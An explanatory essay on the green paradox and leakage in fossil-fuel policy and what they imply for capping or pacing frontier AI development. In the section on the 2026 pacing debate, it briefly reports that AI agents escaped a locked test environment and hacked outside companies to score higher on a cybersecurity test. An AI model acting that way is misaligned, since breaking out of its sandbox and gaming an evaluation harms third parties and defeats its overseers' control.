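# The green paradox, leakage and limits on AI development

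## What are supply-side limits, and what are the two objections to them?

A supply-side limit is a rule that restricts how much of something producers make or extract. A cap on oil extraction is one example, and a cap on the training of large AI models would be another. Demand-side policies, such as fuel taxes and efficiency standards, instead reduce how much buyers use, without restricting how much producers can offer. In climate policy, governments have mostly chosen demand-side policies.

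The Biden administration in the United States restricted both the production and the use of fossil fuels. In January 2021 it paused new oil and gas leasing on federal lands and waters, and it also tightened fuel economy standards for cars. A 2022 article in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, describes the leasing pause as an exception to a long-standing focus on reducing demand. Companies typically need more than five years to develop a lease, so a pause on leasing cuts output only years later, and producers can anticipate the cut.

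The furthest-reaching proposal of this kind is the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not yet exist. According to Amnesty International (2026), countries would stop expanding oil, gas and coal, wind down existing production with wealthy countries going first, and speed up a fair shift to renewable energy. Thirty nations are developing the treaty, according to *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance*, the Fossil Fuel Treaty campaign's statement after the November 2026 climate talks.

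The campaigners modelled their plan on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty's *The Global Just Transition Pillar of the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the building of superintelligent AI, has drafted an international agreement whose first article also follows Article I of the nuclear treaty, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The resemblance between the fossil fuel and AI proposals therefore comes more from this shared model than from one copying the other. Comparing them is still useful, because in both cases governments would stop a dangerous product where companies make it, and some producers might stay outside the agreement. Under MIRI's draft, signatories would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they would have to help, or at least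 not hinder, reasonable efforts to do so.

### Hurry and replacement

Economists have two standard objections to limits that arrive late or cover only some producers. The first is that producers who learn that a limit is coming have a reason to sell as much as they can before it takes effect, so the announcement may bring the harm forward. The second is that when some producers cut back, others may produce more, in which case the world total falls by less than the cut.

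The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn named the objection about time the green paradox. Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, complained that the climate debate was all about demand, although the owners of coal, oil and gas decide how much carbon leaves the ground. His main example is a carbon tax that governments plan to raise every year. Environmentalists like such a schedule because it gives the economy time to adjust, but it also means that an oil owner will earn less from a barrel sold later than from one sold now. If the tax rises fast enough, the owner pumps more today, and warming speeds up. Sinn had worked out the tax argument in 1982, and again with Ngo Van Long in 1985, before he applied it to climate policy.

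Sinn directed his argument at demand-side policies. *The Green Paradox* (Sinn, 2015) concluded that only binding global agreements on quantities could reliably slow warming, and it proposed starting with a worldwide system of tradable emission permits. But his reasoning also applies to supply-side limits, because an owner who expects a ban on extraction has at least as much reason to extract quickly as one who expects a tax.

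Sinn took that step himself with German lignite, a soft brown coal. Germany holds less than 2% of the world's lignite but has 17% of the market, more than any other country, and Sinn suggested that the mine owners dig so fast because they fear the Green Party will close the mines. He put this as a rhetorical question and did not test it against other explanations, so it is best read as a conjecture. *An Introduction to the Green Paradox* (Jensen, Mohlin and colleagues, 2015), a review published alongside his essay, found that extraction costs, limited pumping capacity and other complications mostly weaken the case for concern.

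The objection about place is called leakage. Sinn's 2008 paper applies a stark version of it to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement under which only some countries promised to cut emissions. If those countries burn less oil and oil producers do not change their plans, the price drops until other countries buy exactly what the Kyoto countries gave up, and total emissions do not fall. Sinn compared the Kyoto countries to churchgoers who put money in the collection tray while the people behind them take it out.

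A supply-side limit, by contrast, raises the price. If less oil comes from federal land, oil becomes more expensive, which gives companies on state land, on private land or abroad a reason to drill more. The article in Resources gives the example of a cut of three million barrels a day in American supply. World consumption falls, but by much less than three million barrels a day. If the United States also reduced its own demand by three million barrels a day, the price would not change and other producers would have no new reason to fill the gap. How much of a cut others replace, which economists express as a leakage rate, depends on how strongly producers and buyers respond to price.

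The green paradox and leakage can also add up. Sinn's 2015 essay describes a group of countries that tighten a cap on their own emissions over time. Countries outside the group consume both the fuel that members give up and the extra fuel that worried owners rush to market. Sinn argues that, for a while, the outsiders' increase could exceed the members' cut.

### What a limit on AI would restrict

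A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by having computers adjust billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. Running the finished model is called inference. Both training and inference take compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity, and also the number of arithmetic operations they perform. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the operations used in training as a key determinant of what a model can do. That is a large part of the appeal of limiting compute. Another part is that inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure an ability no model has shown yet.

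The line between production and use carries over fairly well to AI, where training produces new models and inference uses existing ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes limits almost entirely on production. Governments would ban training runs above a set number of operations. They would move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres and track chip production so that new chips went nowhere else. They would also restrict research that undermines the cap, such as how to spread one training run over many sites. Companies could go on running existing models, which the paper does not treat as catastrophically dangerous. The motive for such a strict cap is pessimism about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from the view that developers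 are not on track to solve this problem before they build superintelligence.

A cap differs from the compute thresholds already in law. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion) to train it. A developer that exceeds this threshold takes on extra duties but may still train the model.

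A pause is blunter than a cap because developers would stop improving frontier capabilities altogether, either for a set time or until somebody decided it was safe to continue. A capability threshold would restrict developers only once their systems could do some specified dangerous thing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a version of such a threshold in August 2026. Under its plan, analysts would first work out which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. Once a company crossed the threshold, the government would give it incentives to shift chips and staff to safety research or to putting existing AI to wider use. IFP expects capabilities could still grow much faster under this rule than they do today.

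The mildest limit in the debate is a fixed waiting period between when a developer trains a new model and when it uses that model to help build the next one. The idea only makes sense because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so a delay slows the loop in which each model speeds up the development of its successor.

### The pacing debate of 2026

Campaigners called for a pause in AI development as early as 2023. In 2026 the people who build frontier models began asking for a slower pace themselves, or at least for the means to bring one about. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) connects the change to a run of alarming disclosures:

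- On April 7 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.
- On June 4 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. It disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code.
- On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, in an effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

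A week after that last disclosure, on July 28, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without necessarily stopping it. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. IFP was more reserved and pointed out that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies.

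In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more definite proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thought that an extra year or two spent on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

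*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlined possible legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance. Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It would also try a 14-day waiting period after each model that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei still rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

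That last worry is the main objection, and almost everyone in the debate accepts some form of it. The July letter says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios reported that US companies and policymakers fear China will take the lead if they slow down alone. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* likewise says that regulation that isn't global gives an advantage to developers outside its reach. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* proposes collective pacing, with some way for each party to check that the others are keeping to the agreement.

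The claim that slowing down hurts a company or country by losing it its lead is often confused with leakage, which means that the world's best models arrive almost as soon as they would have anyway. A leader can lose its position without much leakage. If it stops and its nearest rival needs a year to reach the same level, the world may have gained a good part of that year. Amodei defended the six-week delay as a substantial sacrifice because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That small gap also suggests that the delay alone does rather little to slow progress at the frontier.

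The objection about time needs a different test. An oil company that fears a future limit can pump the oil it already owns sooner. An AI developer has no such stock of future models. It might buy chips earlier, or start a large training run before the deadline, but a company in a race may already be moving as fast as its money and chips allow. Whether the fossil fuel objections apply to AI therefore depends on whether a developer that expects a limit has anything it can do sooner, and whether, if it does slow down, a competitor is close enough behind to take over.

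## Why might a limit announced for later speed up extraction now?

The green paradox starts from an oil owner's choice about when to sell. Oil left in the ground this year can be sold next year, so the owner compares today's price with the price later buyers will pay. A limit announced for later can tilt that choice towards selling now, by an amount that depends on extraction costs and the kind of limit.

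### Hotelling's rule

The American economist Harold Hotelling worked out the comparison in 1931. Suppose oil sells for $60 a barrel and costs $20 to extract. The remaining $40 is the scarcity rent, the part of the price above extraction cost that the owner earns because the stock is finite. At an interest rate of 5%, an owner who sells the barrel now and banks the $40 has $42 a year later. Waiting is equally good only if the barrel will earn $42 above its cost next year. In general, an owner is indifferent between selling now and selling later when

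scarcity rent next year = (1 + interest rate) × scarcity rent this year.

The same condition holds for the market as a whole, although no single owner sets the price. If owners expected the rent to grow faster than the interest rate, they would leave oil in the ground because it would be the better investment. With less oil on the market, today's price would rise until waiting had no advantage. If they expected the rent to grow more slowly, they would sell more now, and today's price would fall.

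Sinn's 2008 paper uses a version in which oil becomes more expensive to extract as the stock shrinks. The rise in price over a year must then equal the interest on the rent:

dP/dt = r × (P − g(S)).

Here P is the price, r the interest rate, S the remaining stock and g(S) the cost of extracting the next unit. If extraction costs nothing, the price grows at the interest rate, which is Hotelling's original result.

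A future tax or cap reduces what resource owners can earn by waiting. They then sell more now, which lowers today's price until waiting is again as profitable as selling.

### A two-period example

Suppose competing owners hold 100 units of fuel, which they can sell in either of two periods. In each period, the price equals 100 minus the quantity sold. The interest rate between the periods is 25%, extraction costs nothing, and fuel left over after the second period is worthless.

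If first-period sales are q, the first-period price is 100 − q. Second-period sales are then 100 − q, so the second-period price is q. Hotelling's rule requires q = 1.25 × (100 − q), so owners sell 55.6 units in the first period and 44.4 in the second.

Now the government announces a tax of 20 per unit in the second period. Owners will keep only q − 20 on each unit they sell then, so the condition becomes q − 20 = 1.25 × (100 − q), and first-period sales rise to 64.4 units. If the government instead announces a second-period cap of 30 units, owners can sell the other 70 only in the first period. They sell all 70, even though the price falls to 30, because any they held back would earn nothing.

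If extraction costs 40 per unit, then without any policy, owners sell 51.1 units now and 48.9 later. With the cap, selling 70 units now, as before, would lower the price to 30, and they would lose money on every unit. They stop at 60 units, where the price just covers the cost, and leave 10 in the ground.

| Extraction cost | Second-period policy | Sold first | Sold later | Left in the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
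| 0 | None | 55.6 | 44.4 | 0 |
| 0 | Tax of 20 | 64.4 | 35.6 | 0 |
| 0 | Cap of 30 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 40 | None | 51.1 | 48.9 | 0 |
| 40 | Cap of 30 | 60 | 30 | 10 |

The scarcity rent, which is the gap between the price and the extraction cost, limits how much a future restriction can speed up extraction. Fear of the restriction can push today's price down only as far as the extraction cost, because nobody sells at a loss. When extraction costs nothing, the first-period rent is 44.4 per unit, so the price can fall by that much. With a cost of 40, the rent is only 8.9, and first-period sales cannot rise above 60 however harsh the future restriction is. The green paradox therefore mainly concerns fuels that sell for much more than they cost to produce. Oil was such a fuel when Sinn wrote. He put the average production cost of crude in 2006 at about 15% of its price.

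### The weak and the strong form

In every row of the table with a policy, owners sell more in the first period than they would without it. This is the weak green paradox, a rise in near-term emissions. The strong green paradox is a rise in total climate damage over time, with later damage discounted to its present value. *Going Full Circle* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2013) credits both definitions to the economist Reyer Gerlagh.

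Even in the simplest case, where extraction is free, the strong form depends on an assumption about timing. The cap moves 14.4 units from the second period to the first and leaves the total at 100, which would do no harm if only the total mattered for the climate. Economists usually assume that a ton of carbon emitted early does more discounted damage than one emitted late, partly because the damage starts sooner. Under that assumption, the cap increases the discounted damage.

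With the extraction cost of 40, the cap adds 8.9 units in the first period and removes 18.9 in the second. Total damage then rises only if a late unit does less than 47% as much discounted harm as an early one. If a unit does the same harm no matter when it burns, and society discounts that harm at the same 25%, a late unit does 80% as much discounted harm as an early one. Total damage therefore falls, and the cap causes a weak green paradox but not a strong one.

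A milder limit can do more damage than a strict one. In the version with extraction costs, an announced tax of 20 removes the whole scarcity rent. Owners sell 60 units first and 40 later, so extraction speeds up and nothing stays in the ground. A tax of 30 doesn't speed up extraction any further, because first-period sales are already at their maximum, but it leaves 10 units in the ground, as the cap does.

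Sinn defines the strong form a little differently, as a move further from the efficient speed of extraction, which is slower than the speed markets produce. In his basic model, owners eventually extract everything, so any policy that brings extraction forward is a green paradox in both senses.

### Taxes that rise over time

Sinn argued that markets extract fossil fuels too fast even before any climate policy, because owners ignore the warming they cause and many fear losing their fields to a coup or a rival. An owner with this fear adds the yearly risk of expropriation to the interest rate when discounting future income, so 5% interest and a 3% risk give a discount rate of 8%. Climate policy can further speed up extraction because, as Sinn put it in 2015, an owner who stands to lose the value of a reserve does not care whether rebels or environmentalists are responsible.

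Whether a tax speeds up extraction depends on how it changes over time. A tax that takes the same share of an owner's profits every year does not change the pace of extraction, because it reduces the gains from selling now and selling later in equal proportion. Sinn compares this to connected pistons under equal pressure, none of which moves. If the government's share grows, owners extract faster. An owner whose after-tax share shrinks by 2% a year behaves as if the interest rate were two percentage points higher.

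A tax of a fixed amount per unit has a different effect, because paying 20 next period costs less in present value than paying 20 today. In the example without extraction costs, a tax of 20 in both periods reduces first-period sales from 55.6 to 53.3. A tax of 16 followed by one of 20 leaves them at 55.6, because the tax grows at the 25% interest rate. Sinn's 2015 essay states the general rule using a price wedge, the amount by which a policy would lower the producer's price if owners kept to their old plans. Owners extract sooner if the present value of the wedge grows over time, wait if it shrinks, and change nothing if it stays constant.

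A carbon tax can rise every year and still slow extraction, as long as it rises more slowly than owners' discount rate. A tax announced today that starts years from now rises far faster than that, because it jumps from zero. In *Is There Really A Green Paradox?*, Van der Ploeg and Withagen (2011) calculated the best carbon tax for society in their model. It never falls and always grows more slowly than the discount rate, so a government that could set this tax and keep to it would not cause a green paradox.

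Sinn argues that governments cannot keep to the schedule they announce. No parliament can bind its successors, and owners can anticipate that voters may demand tougher measures than those announced as the world warms. Taxes levied as a percentage of the price leave especially little room for error. By the formula in Sinn's 2008 paper, to avoid speeding up extraction, the rate of such a tax can grow each year by no more than the discount rate times the share of extraction costs in the price. With costs at 15% of the price and a discount rate of 6%, a 20% tax could rise to only about 20.2% after a year.

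The point about commitment seems right, but weak commitment can also slow extraction, because owners who expect a future government to weaken or repeal a carbon tax have a reason to wait. Sinn's conclusion therefore depends on what owners believe about future politics, which cannot be determined from his model.

### Cheaper clean energy

Sinn extended the argument from taxes to almost all government measures to reduce demand for fossil fuels, including home insulation, lighter cars, wind farms and nuclear power. Each lowers the price that fuel owners can expect. If owners expect these measures to become stronger over time, the measures have the same effect as a fast-rising tax.

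Van der Ploeg and Withagen replied that this leaves out what happens when clean energy becomes cheaper than the remaining fuel. Their main model includes a backstop, an unlimited clean source that can perfectly replace fossil fuel at a fixed cost. No one will pay more for fuel than for the backstop, so the backstop's cost caps the fuel price.

In the two-period example, where extraction costs 40 per unit, the effect of a price ceiling depends on its height. Suppose a backstop becomes available in the second period at a price of 45. Owners can still earn 5 per unit then, so they sell all their fuel, but faster, with 56 units in the first period and 44 in the second. Now suppose a subsidy lowers the backstop's price to 38. Nobody can sell fuel at a profit in the second period, so owners sell 60 units in the first and leave 40 in the ground for good.

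In van der Ploeg and Withagen's model, extraction costs rise as the stock shrinks, so the change is more gradual. Owners extract until the next unit would cost more than the backstop. A subsidy always speeds up extraction in the early years, which is the weak green paradox. If the backstop costs more than extracting the last unit of fuel, owners exhaust the stock and the subsidy only makes them finish sooner, which leads to the strong green paradox. If the backstop costs less, a larger subsidy leaves more fuel unburned, and total damage falls in most of the paper's calculations.

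Oddly, this implies that a government that cannot tax carbon might do better to tax expensive clean energy than to subsidise it a little, because the tax delays the exhaustion of the fuel. A subsidy large enough to undercut the fuel can do better still. The paper also concedes to Sinn that where nobody pays for carbon emissions, owners are more likely to exhaust their stocks, which makes the strong form more likely too.

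The results are more favorable to subsidies when the cost of clean energy varies and some of it is already in use alongside fossil fuel. A subsidy then replaces some fossil fuel immediately, so owners take longer to run out even if they eventually extract everything. The paper considers it more likely that a market without a carbon tax will use only fossil fuel at first and eventually exhaust it. That seems too pessimistic for electricity, where wind and solar plants already operate alongside coal and gas.

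Sinn doubts that any energy source is a true backstop. In 2008 he argued that hydrogen takes up too much space to power aircraft, and that growing biofuel for all the world's transport would take as much land as all existing agriculture. His 2015 essay turned to wind and solar power, whose output varies with the weather. Smoothing Germany's output in 2013 would have taken 3,500 pumped-storage plants, which store energy by pumping water uphill, and the country had less than a hundredth as many. A source that can replace only part of the fuel lowers its price without capping it, so Sinn's original argument still holds. This objection weakens as storage gets cheaper. He also questioned why reducing total carbon should matter more than slowing its release, given that economists discount the future.

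Gronwald, Long and Roepke (2016), in *Simultaneous Supplies of Dirty Energy and Capacity Constrained Clean Energy*, studied a case between the two positions. Clean energy in their model is a perfect substitute, but producers can supply only a limited amount at a time. They used data from the world oil market to set the model's numbers and compared two ways of helping clean energy:

- A 25% subsidy lowered total damage by about 10%, although early emissions rose. It made clean energy profitable sooner, so the oil lasted longer.
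- A 20% increase in clean capacity raised total damage by about 5%. It lowered the highest price that the last oil could ever fetch, which gave owners a strong reason to sell sooner.

Two similar-sounding policies had opposite effects on total damage. The second produced a strong green paradox in a model with a good clean substitute, so having such a substitute does not rule out the paradox.

A backstop also changes the effect of some taxes. Österle (2012), in *Fossil Fuel Extraction and Climate Policy*, added a backstop to Sinn's model and examined a sales tax that rises just fast enough to have no effect in the original model. Buyers will not pay more than the backstop costs, so owners cannot pass the tax on when they sell the last of their fuel. For some of that fuel, the price after tax is less than the cost of extraction, so owners leave it in the ground. They also extract less at every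 date than they would without the tax.

### Exploration and investment

Sinn's model assumes that owners already have a known stock. Real companies have to find oil before they can sell it, and a tax on future profits makes the search less worthwhile. In Österle's model, a company first pays for exploration and then extracts whatever it has found. The government takes a growing share of the profits, a policy that always backfires in Sinn's model. The policy still makes Österle's company extract its stock faster, but the stock is smaller, and total emissions fall.

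Which effect is stronger depends on how high the tax starts and how fast it grows. Suppose the interest rate is 4%, the tax shrinks the company's share of profits by 2% a year, the cost of finding one more unit doubles when total discoveries double, and demand falls by 1% when the price rises by 1%. Under Österle's formulas, a weak green paradox then occurs only if the tax starts below a third of profits. The strong form, in which total damage rises, also depends on how quickly the discounted harm of emissions declines when they come later. If it declines by 2% for each year of delay, total damage falls whatever the starting rate. If it declines by 10% a year, total damage rises when the tax starts below about 13%, so a tax that is high from the beginning is safer than a low one that climbs.

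This reply is limited because its model assumes that the company knows about the tax when it decides how much to explore. Companies have already spent the money to find existing fields, and a new announcement cannot make those fields smaller. Sinn's argument therefore applies much more strongly to known fields than to undiscovered oil.

The prospect of a new technology can have the same double effect as a tax. *Breakthrough Renewables and the Green Paradox* (van der Ploeg, 2018) models an oil monopolist who faces a 10% chance each year that clean energy will suddenly become much cheaper. Before the breakthrough, the monopolist extracts 15.5% of the remaining stock per year, compared with 8% without that threat. But the threat also makes exploration less profitable, so there is less oil to extract. The smaller stock can outweigh the faster extraction, most easily when exploration responds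 strongly to the oil price and demand responds weakly.

The effect of an announced limit depends on equipment as well as discoveries. Suppose an offshore platform needs ten years of sales to earn back its cost, and a government announces a ban that will start in five years. A company that has not yet built the platform will cancel it, and so will produce less even before the ban starts. If the platform is already built, the company has a strong reason to extract as much as it can before then.

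Research on political risk offers some evidence. Sinn cites a study by Henning Bohn and Robert Deacon, which found that countries with higher political risk tend to extract oil more slowly, because the risk discourages investment in new fields and equipment. He points out that the study also found faster extraction after frequent coups or changes of constitution, and slower extraction under dictators than in democracies. He interprets this to mean that the families who control the oil see democracy as a threat to their ownership and extract faster when it approaches. He may be right about that, but the study's overall pattern is evidence against the idea that owners extract faster when their ownership is less secure.

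### A cap that starts later

A cap fixes the quantity that owners may sell and lets the price adjust. In the example without extraction costs, the second-period cap of 30 works like an announced tax of 32.5, so it speeds up extraction more than the tax of 20 does. The cap also guarantees that owners sell no more than 30 units later, whereas a government that sets a tax has to guess how far sales will fall. But a delayed cap does not limit sales before it starts. Sinn compares an owner who expects tighter limits to a farmer who brings in the harvest during light rain because a storm is coming. A cap that also covered the first period would limit these early sales too.

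The two-period example exaggerates the rush in one respect. It has no later period, so owners must sell the fuel that the cap displaces in the first period or leave it in the ground. Di Maria and colleagues modelled a longer horizon, in which a government announces a cap on yearly emissions that will take effect some years later. Owners extract more until the cap begins, then sell exactly what it allows. Once the remaining stock is so small that they would sell less anyway, the cap no longer restricts them. In this model they eventually extract everything, but they can sell some of the displaced fuel after the cap stops restricting them instead of before it begins.

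How much extraction owners bring forward depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Buyers have to burn the extra fuel before the cap starts, and if demand hardly responds to price, owners would have to cut the price a great deal to sell it. Di Maria and colleagues proved that the jump in early extraction is smaller the less demand responds. Power stations and car owners cannot quickly switch to a fuel that is cheaper for only a few years, so this may substantially limit early extraction.

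Owners also have to be able to pump faster. Suppose that owners in the example without extraction costs can produce at most 60 units in the first period. The cap of 30 then leaves 10 units in the ground, even though they would have been profitable to sell. If owners can produce no more than the 55.6 units they were already selling, the announcement doesn't speed up extraction, and the cap leaves 14.4 units in the ground.

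Companies will build new wells and mines in response to an announced cap only if it is far enough away for them to recover the cost, which takes years. Existing spare capacity is the bigger danger, because its owners can use it immediately and at little expense.

Di Maria and colleagues reviewed the theory in 2013 and judged that a green paradox becomes less likely as models become more realistic, although they could not rule out the weak form. They also noted that none of the papers they reviewed estimated the size of the effect. Estimating it requires data on what producers did when governments announced limits.

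## Have fossil fuel producers hurried before expected limits?

To test the green paradox, economists need to know what fuel owners believed about future policy and when those beliefs changed. Governments debate climate laws for months or years, so owners have often adjusted before a law passes. Researchers have found several ways around this problem. Some studied fuel prices and others studied how much companies invest, but few studied how much fuel producers extracted.

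Total emissions depend on how much fuel producers extract over all the years until they stop. A fall in today's price suggests that buyers are burning somewhat more now, which is the weak green paradox, but it doesn't show whether they will burn more in total. Investment is a better guide to later years, because a platform that nobody builds cannot produce oil. But a company that drills a field early may only be extracting oil sooner than it otherwise would, not extracting more of it.

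### Oil prices and a climate bill that failed

The most careful price test concerns the Waxman-Markey bill, which the US Congress debated in 2009 and 2010. The bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions across the economy and let companies trade emission permits. The House of Representatives passed it, but the Senate never did. During the debate, people could bet on a prediction market called Intrade, where a contract paid one dollar if the United States set up a cap-and-trade system by the end of 2010. A price of 40 cents meant bettors saw roughly a 40% chance. The price peaked at 57 cents, when the House passed the bill.

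Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, compared daily changes in these odds with daily changes in the price of oil futures, which are contracts for oil delivered one to 24 months later. Using 420 trading days of data and controlling for stock market movements, they estimated that oil futures prices would have fallen by 3.4% if the bill's chances had gone from zero to 100%.

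That estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% range from a fall of about 7% to no fall at all. The estimated effect was much larger, at 7.1%, on the 26 days when the odds moved by at least five percentage points, but it drops to 4.0% when the calculation uses all 420 days to establish how oil normally moves with the stock market. The larger figure is therefore probably due partly to the small number of days.

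The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because Norman and Schlenker ruled out several other explanations:

- Cheap oil might have made the bill easier to pass. But the big swings in the odds mostly followed political events, such as a senator joining or abandoning the bill, and public accounts of those decisions do not mention oil prices.
- Traders might have expected the bill to slow the economy. In that case copper and aluminium should have become cheaper too, and neither showed a significant change.
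- Demand for oil might have been falling for some unrelated reason. Unsold oil would then have piled up in storage, whereas the amount in storage fell when the bill's chances improved, although this result is also only weakly significant.

They also looked at two court cases. In June 2015 a Dutch court unexpectedly ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Oil futures fell by 0.5% to 0.9% more than expected from the stock market's movement that day. Futures also fell by about 0.5% on the day in 2006 when newspapers reported that a key US Supreme Court justice seemed to favour the states suing for limits on carbon dioxide from cars. These results add little, because oil prices often move by more than 1% in a day for reasons unconnected with climate policy.

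Norman and Schlenker estimated the effect on consumption by multiplying the price effect by an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity buyers want when the price rises by 1%. Their long-run elasticity of −0.6, taken from earlier research, implies that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption by about 2% before its limits took effect. An earlier version of the paper, from May 2024, estimated a rise of 2–4%.

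Even 2% may be too high for the first year or so, because drivers and factories take time to adjust to a lower price. The paper's short-run elasticity of −0.26 would give 0.9%. The paper uses this lower figure to estimate the effect of the debate itself, since the bill never passed. By its estimate, 20 months of debate led the world to burn an extra 8 to 10 million tonnes of oil, about as much as it uses in a day.

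This study used futures prices, which reflect what traders expected producers to do over the following two years. It did not observe any producer pumping faster. Output from existing wells responds very little to price, and new wells take months to drill, so the first extra oil would have come from storage tanks. The evidence supports the weak green paradox but, because it covers only two years, cannot test the strong one, which depends on what happens over decades.

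### Older tests

An earlier test used the US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990 to limit power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions from 1995. Owners of high-sulphur coal had the most to lose and several years to sell before the limits began. Norman and Schlenker cite Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf as reporting in 2014 that the price of this coal fell after the law passed. The theory predicts this fall, but a lower price does not prove that power stations burned more of the coal.

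Derek Lemoine's 2017 study used the collapse of the Senate's climate effort to test whether the threat of a limit had been holding coal prices down. If it had, prices should have risen when the threat receded. Senator Lindsay Graham, a Republican whose support had raised hopes for a bill, abandoned it in April 2010, and coal futures rose by an unusual amount on Monday, April 26.

This test is weak because it relies on one event whose timing is unclear. Norman and Schlenker note that the betting odds had already fallen by five points on Saturday and five more on Sunday, then rose by almost five on Monday. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill was also unfolding in the Gulf of Mexico that week. When they repeated their own test with coal futures over the whole 20 months, they found a fall of only 1%, which could easily be due to chance. They suggest that air pollution rules already restricted American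 coal so much that its owners had little scarcity rent left to lose. If so, the weak response fits the theory, which predicts a rush only where the rent is large.

Norman and Schlenker also cite two other studies, which looked at production and investment rather than prices. Grafton and colleagues (2014) found that growth in biofuel production, which competes with oil, increased oil production. Merrill (2018) found that American oil and gas companies sped up investment in wells after climate bills emerged from committees in Congress. Both results suggest that producers hurried, but cause and effect could run the other way. For example, governments may find it easier to subsidise biofuels when demand for all fuels is growing.

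### Investment after the Paris Agreement

Cancelling a platform because of an expected limit is an example of what economists call the divestment effect, which works against the green paradox.

*The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* (Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti, 2023), a study by economists at the International Monetary Fund, models a 25% carbon tax that a government announces five years in advance. In the model, output depends on equipment that wears out and is slow to replace, while reserves are so large that they never run out. Companies cut investment as soon as they hear about the tax, so production gradually shrinks and the price of oil rises until the tax begins. A standard green paradox model instead predicts higher production and lower prices before the tax begins.

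To find out which effect was stronger in practice, the IMF economists used transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers of listed companies answer questions from financial analysts. They measured a company's exposure to climate policy by how often phrases such as "carbon tax" came up. Their data run from 2012 to 2019 and cover up to 117 oil and gas companies, which together account for about 40% of world production.

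When a company's exposure was higher by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, it invested about 3% less. Uncertainty about climate policy had a slightly larger effect, about 4%. Bogmans and colleagues applied the first result to the rise in each company's exposure after the 2015 Paris Agreement and calculated that climate policy had reduced the industry's investment by 6.5% by 2019. That is modest compared with the effect of the oil price, which fell by about half after 2014. They estimate that a fall of that size lowers investment by 20% relative to companies outside the energy sector.

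*Burn now or never?*, by Adolfsen, Heissel and colleagues at the European Central Bank (ECB), used the same database of earnings calls and came to the opposite conclusion. It divided 103 fossil fuel companies into two equal groups by how much their calls had discussed climate change between 2010 and 2015. After the Paris Agreement, investment by the group that had discussed it more rose by about 32% relative to the other group. The difference was in spending on fossil fuels, with no sign of a shift to other kinds of investment.

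| | Bogmans and colleagues | Adolfsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Oil and gas producers and drillers | The same, plus refiners and coal miners |
| Years | 2012–2019 | 2010–2021 |
| Exposure | Talk of climate regulation, measured every year | All talk of climate change, averaged over 2010–2015 |
| Outcome | Investment, adjusted for company size | Investment as a share of existing plant and equipment |
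| Effect of higher exposure | Less investment | More investment relative to less exposed companies |

Both groups of companies in the ECB study cut their investment sharply after 2015. By the study's estimates, the less exposed companies reduced their investment rate by about half and the more exposed ones by just over a third. The 32% is the gap that opened between them, not an increase in investment that would suggest a rush to extract.

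Adolfsen and colleagues attribute the general decline to cheap oil. They argue that if the Paris Agreement had discouraged investment, the companies most exposed to climate change should have cut the most. This is reasonable if more and less exposed companies would otherwise have coped equally well with the fall in oil prices, but they may not have. The more exposed companies were typically four times as large, and their share prices were less sensitive to the oil price. Adolfsen and colleagues checked for both problems. Allowing companies of different sizes to follow different trends reduced the gap between the groups only to about 28%, and sensitivity to the oil price did not seem to explain it either. These checks help, but with about a hundred companies it is hard to separate the effect of exposure from the other differences between an oil major and a small driller.

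They also criticise the IMF study for comparing oil companies with the rest of the economy, because cheap oil hurts producers and helps most other businesses. The criticism is right about the IMF's finding that oil and gas investment after 2015 was 22.6% lower than investment in other sectors, a number the IMF economists themselves treat as an upper bound. The criticism is much weaker against the 6.5%, because that calculation compares oil and gas companies with one another and allows for a separate industry-wide change in their investment each year.

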